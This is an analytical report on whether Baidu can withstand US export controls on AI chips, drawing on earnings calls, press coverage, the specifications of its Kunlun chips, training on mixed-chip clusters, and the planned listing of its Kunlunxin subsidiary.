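Li offered reassurance about the next year or two but acknowledged a problem in the long run, and journalists differed in which they emphasized. After the November 2023 call, *US chip export rules to have limited impact on Baidu* (Fan, 2023), in the state-run China Daily, led with the reassurance. *Baidu Is Looking for AI Chip Alternatives* (Liu, 2023) opened by saying that the controls would slow AI progress in the long term.

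Liu also changed the meaning of one of Li's claims by leaving out that it applied only to inference. In Liu's article, Li says that Baidu does not need chips with too much computing power, so he appears to be claiming that Baidu could also train its models perfectly well on weak chips. Fan's article quotes Li correctly.

Coverage of the February 2024 call differed even more sharply. Data Center Dynamics put Baidu's claim of minimal impact in its headline, though it also noted that Li had not said whether Baidu would fall behind its global peers. Tom's Hardware presented the call as an admission that Baidu might never again have leading-edge GPUs. It went further in its opening sentence, reporting that Baidu had told investors it "would not be able to" buy them, when Li had said only that it "may not have access" in the long run. Both outlets were following a report in The Register, so the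 difference came from emphasis rather than separate reporting.

Banks and brokerages write mainly for paying clients, so few of their judgments from the time are public. One exception is an October 2023 estimate by Bernstein Research, reported in the Wall Street Journal's story on the cancelled orders. Its analysts calculated that training AI systems on Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017, would cost 30% more because developers would need more chips and therefore more energy. The estimate is not about Baidu or its reserve, but it gives Li's argument some support, since a company as rich as Baidu could afford to pay 30% more to train a model. It does not account for the harder problems of getting enough of the old chips and making so many of them work together.

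### Tencent and Alibaba

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, had similarly reassured investors a week before Li's first answer. He said the company had one of the largest inventories of AI chips in China, enough to develop its Hunyuan model for "at least a couple more generations". He attributed this to Tencent having been the first Chinese company to order the H800, according to Li Dan (2023), who reported his remarks in TMTPost.

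Lau did not give a number either, but he told investors more than Li did. He named a chip, compared Tencent's holdings with those of its rivals, and described the reserve by how many models it could support instead of how many years it would last. If Tencent did have one of the largest inventories, Baidu's may have been smaller, which would matter a lot for Li's claim that Baidu could keep its lead at home.

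Alibaba was much gloomier about the same export controls. That month it shelved its plan to spin off its cloud division and blamed the uncertainty the controls had created. Fortune (2023) reported this alongside Li's assurance that Baidu had enough chips for the near term.

The three companies' statements conflict less than they seem to. A company can keep improving its own model for some time with a fixed number of chips, by training more efficiently or taking longer over each version. But a company that rents out computing power needs more chips whenever its customers want more capacity, so losing new supplies limits its growth almost immediately. Lau made a similar distinction, admitting that the controls could affect Tencent's cloud business even though Hunyuan was safe. He hoped to move much of the company's inference to weaker chips. Baidu also rented out computing power, and Li's forecast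 to investors that it could keep improving ERNIE did not cover how many chips would be left for those customers.

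## Evidence on the move to Kunlun and other domestic chips

Li predicted that in the longer term Baidu could manage with weaker chips because its software would make up the difference. By 2026 the company was relying heavily on Kunlun, a chip family he had not mentioned in his answers in 2023 and 2024. Baidu's subsidiary Kunlunxin designs the chips and sells them to Baidu and other companies.

### The Kunlun generations

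Baidu announced the first Kunlun in 2018, four years before the export controls. The process sizes in the table, given in nanometres, are industry labels for manufacturing methods. A smaller number generally means more transistors in the same area.

| Chip | Timing | Specifications |
|---|---|---|
| First Kunlun | Mass production from 2020 | 14 nm; 260 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers; 150 watts |
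| Second Kunlun | Mass production from August 2021 | 7 nm; two to three times as fast as the first, according to Baidu |
| P800 | First cluster of 10,000 in February 2025 | About 345 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers |
| M100 | Planned for early 2026 | For inference; no speed given at the November 2026 launch event |
| M300 | Planned for early 2027 | For training and inference; no detailed figures |

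The P800's speed is the figure the trade press usually gives. It is slightly higher than that of Nvidia's A100 (312 trillion), which came out in 2020, about a third of the H100's and H800's (989 trillion), and more than twice the H20's. These are all theoretical maximums, and how close a chip gets to its maximum in training depends on memory, links to other chips and software.

It is unclear whether the M100 has shipped in any quantity. On 12 November 2026 Baidu said the chip had launched on schedule, according to 东方财富网's *百度明年上市1024卡超节点，称支持五万亿参数模型训练* (2026), a Southern Metropolis Daily story. Four days later, Baidu said in its quarterly results that the chip was first shown publicly in July and should be ready for mass production by the end of the year, as 第一财经's *百度昆仑芯M100预计年底前具备量产条件* (2026) reports. The two statements are consistent only if "launched" means that Baidu was offering a chip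 it could not yet make in volume. The results are the better evidence, because Baidu publishes them through the stock exchange and has more to lose if they are wrong. By that account, volume production was running most of a year behind the original date.

Baidu promotes the M100 as good value for money, but this does not show how fast it is compared with Nvidia's chips. In September 2026 the chip was added to an official Chinese list of secure and reliable AI chips, which makes it easier to sell to government bodies and state-owned companies.

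The M300 matters more for Li's claim because Baidu intends it for training too. Baidu plans to sell a system of 1,024 linked chips in 2027, which will use M300s, according to a person the newspaper cites. Baidu says the system will support training a 5-trillion-parameter model and will have 2.5 times the training performance of its predecessor. If the predecessor is the 512-chip system Baidu announced in 2025, doubling the number of chips would account for most of that gain.

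### How chips from different makers share a training job

Until it had enough Kunlun chips, Baidu planned to train on a mix of whatever chips it could get. In May 2024, Li said it had done this efficiently on clusters of "hundreds, even thousands of GPUs", according to Equibles. Clusters of that size are useful, but leading developers were already training on tens of thousands of GPUs.

Developers usually divide such a job according to how much data the chips have to exchange. Splitting a single large multiplication among several chips creates the most traffic, because the chips have to swap partial results many times in each step. It makes sense to keep this work inside one server, among identical chips with fast links. Servers from one maker can then handle the model's first layers and servers from another the later layers, so that only the output of one group has to cross to the other.

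Alternatively, each group can hold a complete copy of the model and work on a different share of the text. Each group calculates how its copy should change. The groups then average these changes over the network, apply the average to every copy, and start the next step.

Each chipmaker writes communication software for its own chips, which makes it harder to combine different makers' chips in one cluster. A mixed cluster needs a common layer that works with all of them, and general-purpose software tends to be slower. 财新网's *财报公告* (2026), a sponsored article, gives a small example from Baidu's inference work. An automated system replaced specialised communication code on P800s with a general version, but speed fell by 14% in that test and Baidu dropped the idea.

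Because the groups have to combine their results before the next step, the faster chips wait for the slowest. Suppose a cluster has 100 fast chips that each process 10 pieces of text per second, and 100 slow ones that each process 5. If a batch of 3,000 pieces is split equally, every chip gets 15. The fast chips finish in 1.5 seconds and the slow ones in 3, so the cluster processes 1,000 pieces per second, no more than the fast chips could process alone. If the fast chips get 20 pieces each and the slow ones 10, they all finish in 2 seconds, and the cluster processes 1,500 per second.

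Slow links cause a similar delay. If the chips must stop calculating for half a second after each 2-second step to exchange results, throughput falls from 1,500 to 1,200. Developers try to reduce this delay by sending the first results while the chips are still calculating the rest.

Baidu said in 2024 that mixing chips reduced throughput by no more than 5%. This probably means a loss relative to the combined speed of the same chips running separately. In the example, a 5% loss would leave 1,425 pieces per second. But 200 fast chips would process 2,000, so the mixed cluster would be 29% slower than the one Baidu would have built if it could have bought the better chip.

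Baidu also reported that the share of valid training time rose from 98% in 2023 to 99.5% in 2024. In a 30-day run, that reduces the time lost to interruptions from about 14 hours to less than 4.

Both figures show that Baidu wastes little of the computing power it has, but Li's claim also requires that it has enough. A cluster of very slow chips could do excellently on both. The figures don't measure how fast each chip is, how close it gets to its maximum speed, what proportion of the cluster is domestic, or how much electricity the cluster uses.

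### Which models Baidu trained on Kunlun

Training a leading model is a harder test of Kunlun than inference. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model a little further on narrower data, falls between the two.

The evidence for inference is strong. In November 2026 Baidu released a version of ERNIE for search and reasoning that runs on a single server with eight Kunlun chips. Baidu said that adapting the model and chips to each other cut the cost of using its inference software by more than 30%, and that the return on investment was 50% better than on comparable chips. 东方财富网's *百度加快布局推理芯片 昆仑芯M300与天池1024卡超节点计划明年上市* (2026) points out that Baidu did not explain how it calculated the return, which chips it compared, or how it ran the test.

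Baidu also says it got another model, ERNIE 5.5 Flash, to generate text on P800s about 6.2 times as fast as a baseline, in a test that rewarded quick responses. 财新网's sponsored article does not describe how well Baidu had already tuned the baseline. Even so, a gain of that size on unchanged hardware supports Li's argument that software matters a great deal for inference, though it doesn't show whether the result is close to what an Nvidia chip can do.

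For training, the clearest public example is Qianfan-VL, a family of models that read images and text, which Baidu released in September 2025. Baidu said it trained them entirely on P800s, using more than 5,000 for a single task with over 90% scaling efficiency, meaning the chips did over 90% of the work they would have done if adding chips caused no delay. However, the largest model has 70 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ERNIE models, and the language parts were based on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The project shows that Kunlun chips can handle serious training, but it doesn't establish that they can train a leading model from scratch.

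Baidu trained the largest ERNIE 4.5 language model on 2,016 Nvidia H800 chips, which ran at 47% of their maximum speed, according to the model's technical report from mid-2025. Nvidia could no longer sell the H800 in China after October 2023, so these chips were probably part of the reserve Li had described. ERNIE 4.5 is therefore good evidence that the reserve was useful, but little evidence of whether Baidu could replace it.

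On paper, it would take about 5,800 P800s to match those H800s. In April 2025, a month after releasing ERNIE 4.5, Baidu announced a cluster of 30,000 P800s. Li said it could train several models at once, each with hundreds of billions of parameters, or let 1,000 customers fine-tune smaller models. The cluster has more than enough computing power to train a model like ERNIE 4.5, even if its chips run much less efficiently than Nvidia's. But Li described what the cluster could do, and did not name a leading model that Baidu had trained on it.

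It is less certain which chips Baidu used to train ERNIE 5.0. In September 2025, two months before the model's release, The Information reported that Baidu was experimenting with Kunlun P800 chips to train new versions of ERNIE but still used Nvidia chips for its most advanced models. Given that report, Baidu may have trained part of ERNIE 5.0 on Kunlun chips, but it probably still needed Nvidia's at the time.

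The American export approvals also suggest that Baidu could still make use of Nvidia's products on a large scale, whether or not the chips arrived. The 43,000 chips approved for Baidu would, if they were all H200s, have about four times the theoretical computing power of the 30,000-chip Kunlun cluster.

### Who makes the chips

Kunlunxin designs chips but has no factory, so the export controls can still affect Baidu when it uses Chinese-designed chips. Samsung made the first Kunlun chip in South Korea. Baidu's recent announcements do not name the manufacturer of the P800 or the M100.

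The American rules apply to many foreign factories because they use American equipment and software. If the P800's reported speed is right, its performance score is 345 × 16 = 5,520, above the threshold of 4,800. In that case, such a factory would have needed a licence since late 2023 to make the chip for Baidu. In November 2024 Reuters reported that the US government had ordered the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to stop shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. In January 2025 BIS told manufacturers to presume that any processor made on a 16-nanometre or finer process was restricted, unless an approved designer or packaging company vouched for it.

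SMIC, the largest Chinese chip manufacturer, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. It can still make advanced 7-nanometre chips with older machines, but this takes more steps and more of the chips come out faulty. Huawei and other Chinese chip designers also want the same limited capacity.

Another constraint is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and quickly supply it with data. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it, and BIS restricted its sale to China in December 2024. In August 2024, Reuters reported that Baidu and Huawei were stockpiling Samsung's memory in anticipation of restrictions. Baidu may therefore have had a second reserve, of memory for its own chips, but the size of this reserve is as unclear as the size of the first.

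Baidu's comments in 2026 suggest that chip production was still a constraint. On the August call, management said chip supply might remain constrained in the short term, according to *百度高管回应昆仑芯上市进展* (刘, 2026). In November, Li said that over the long term Baidu would improve its chips and increase output as China's semiconductor supply chain matured, according to *李彦宏：继续推进昆仑芯上市流程，AI原生应用尚处在非常早期的阶段* (澎湃新闻, 2026). His remark implies that Baidu expects to depend on Chinese manufacturers, and that they cannot yet make as many chips as it wants.

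### Management's account since May 2025

Baidu began to talk more openly about domestic chips after the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025. On the earnings call that May, Dou Shen, the head of the cloud unit, said "domestically developed self-sufficient chips" and increasingly efficient Chinese software would support AI development in China. He also said Baidu could build strong applications without the most advanced chips. Li had made a similar argument a year earlier, but Shen gave domestic chips a larger role.

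By August 2026 Li was telling investors that Kunlun had developed and sold three generations of AI chips and that demand was strong, according to 东方财富网's *李彦宏：昆仑芯已完成三代AI芯片的研发和商业化，未来将继续推进产品布局* (2026). Management also argued that tight supply was making customers more interested in domestic chips. Chinese pressure on companies to avoid Nvidia would have the same effect, so the demand does not reflect Kunlun's quality alone.

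In the third quarter of 2026, Baidu's revenue from AI cloud infrastructure was 8.2 billion yuan, up 94% from a year earlier. Growth in the previous quarter had been 50%, according to 东方财富网's *百度第三季度GPU云收入增长191%，昆仑芯M100预计年底前具备量产条件* (2026). Revenue from renting out AI chips, which Baidu calls GPU cloud, rose 191%. AI cloud infrastructure is a narrower category than the cloud revenue Baidu reported in early 2025, so the 8.2 billion yuan is not directly comparable with the 6.7 billion yuan reported then.

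The growth is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage. To nearly triple its revenue in a year, a company that rents out computing power needs more chips, much higher prices or much fuller use of the chips it has. Goldman Sachs, quoted in 财新网's sponsored article, linked the improvement in the cloud business to better use of existing computing power, and noted that more customers were paying in advance and signing longer contracts. But GPU cloud revenue doesn't show whose chips customers are renting, so it can't establish how much of the growth came from Kunlun.

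Li also said in November that customers had wanted computing power mainly for training but now wanted it about equally for inference, which he expected to drive demand for AI chips in the long run. If he is right, the market is moving towards inference, the work Kunlun is best suited to.

### Outside sales and the planned listing

Kunlunxin has found customers beyond Baidu. In August 2025 it won orders worth more than 1 billion yuan for a China Mobile project. A year later Baidu said it had delivered several P800 clusters of about 10,000 chips since the start of 2025, and that deliveries ranged from a few dozen chips to tens of thousands. By November 2026 Baidu had sold more than 30 Kunlun clusters, but it did not give their sizes.

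A person at Kunlunxin told Southern Metropolis Daily in June 2026 that its business with outside customers had overtaken its supplies to Baidu. The newspaper also reported that Tencent had become a customer and that ByteDance was considering the chips, though ByteDance has denied buying from Kunlunxin. Tencent's purchase is stronger evidence for the chips than Baidu's own use, because Tencent competes with Baidu and has no reason to support its chip business. But Tencent may have bought Kunlun chips because it could not get enough of Nvidia's.

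JPMorgan's analysts forecast in November 2025 that Baidu's chip sales would increase sixfold to 8 billion yuan in 2026, an average of 2 billion per quarter. Baidu does not report these sales separately. In the third quarter of 2026, GPU cloud, Kunlunxin and paid access to models together made up more than half of the 8.2 billion yuan of AI cloud infrastructure revenue, according to 东方财富网's *百度Q3电话会：AI云基础设施的投资回收周期正在缩短* (2026). The forecast is therefore possible, but unless the three made up well over half, it would leave little more than 2 billion for the other two businesses. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs also earn fees from arranging share sales, and a sale of Kunlunxin shares would be large.

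Baidu said in January 2026 that Kunlunxin had filed confidentially for a listing in Hong Kong. In June The Information reported that Kunlunxin was aiming for a valuation of $50 billion and had asked prospective investors to buy chips worth three to seven times the shares they wanted. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Straits Times' *Baidu’s AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026). If the report is true, some of Kunlunxin's orders may reflect demand for its shares more than for its chips.

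In May, Kunlunxin also began preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies. On 3 November Baidu denied rumours that the Hong Kong listing would be delayed, and said the rules on confidential filings prevented it from describing its progress (可, 2026, *昆仑芯IPO推迟？百度回应*). Later that month Li said the process was continuing. Before listing in Hong Kong, Kunlunxin would have to publish a prospectus with its audited sales and an account of how far it depends on its largest customers and suppliers.
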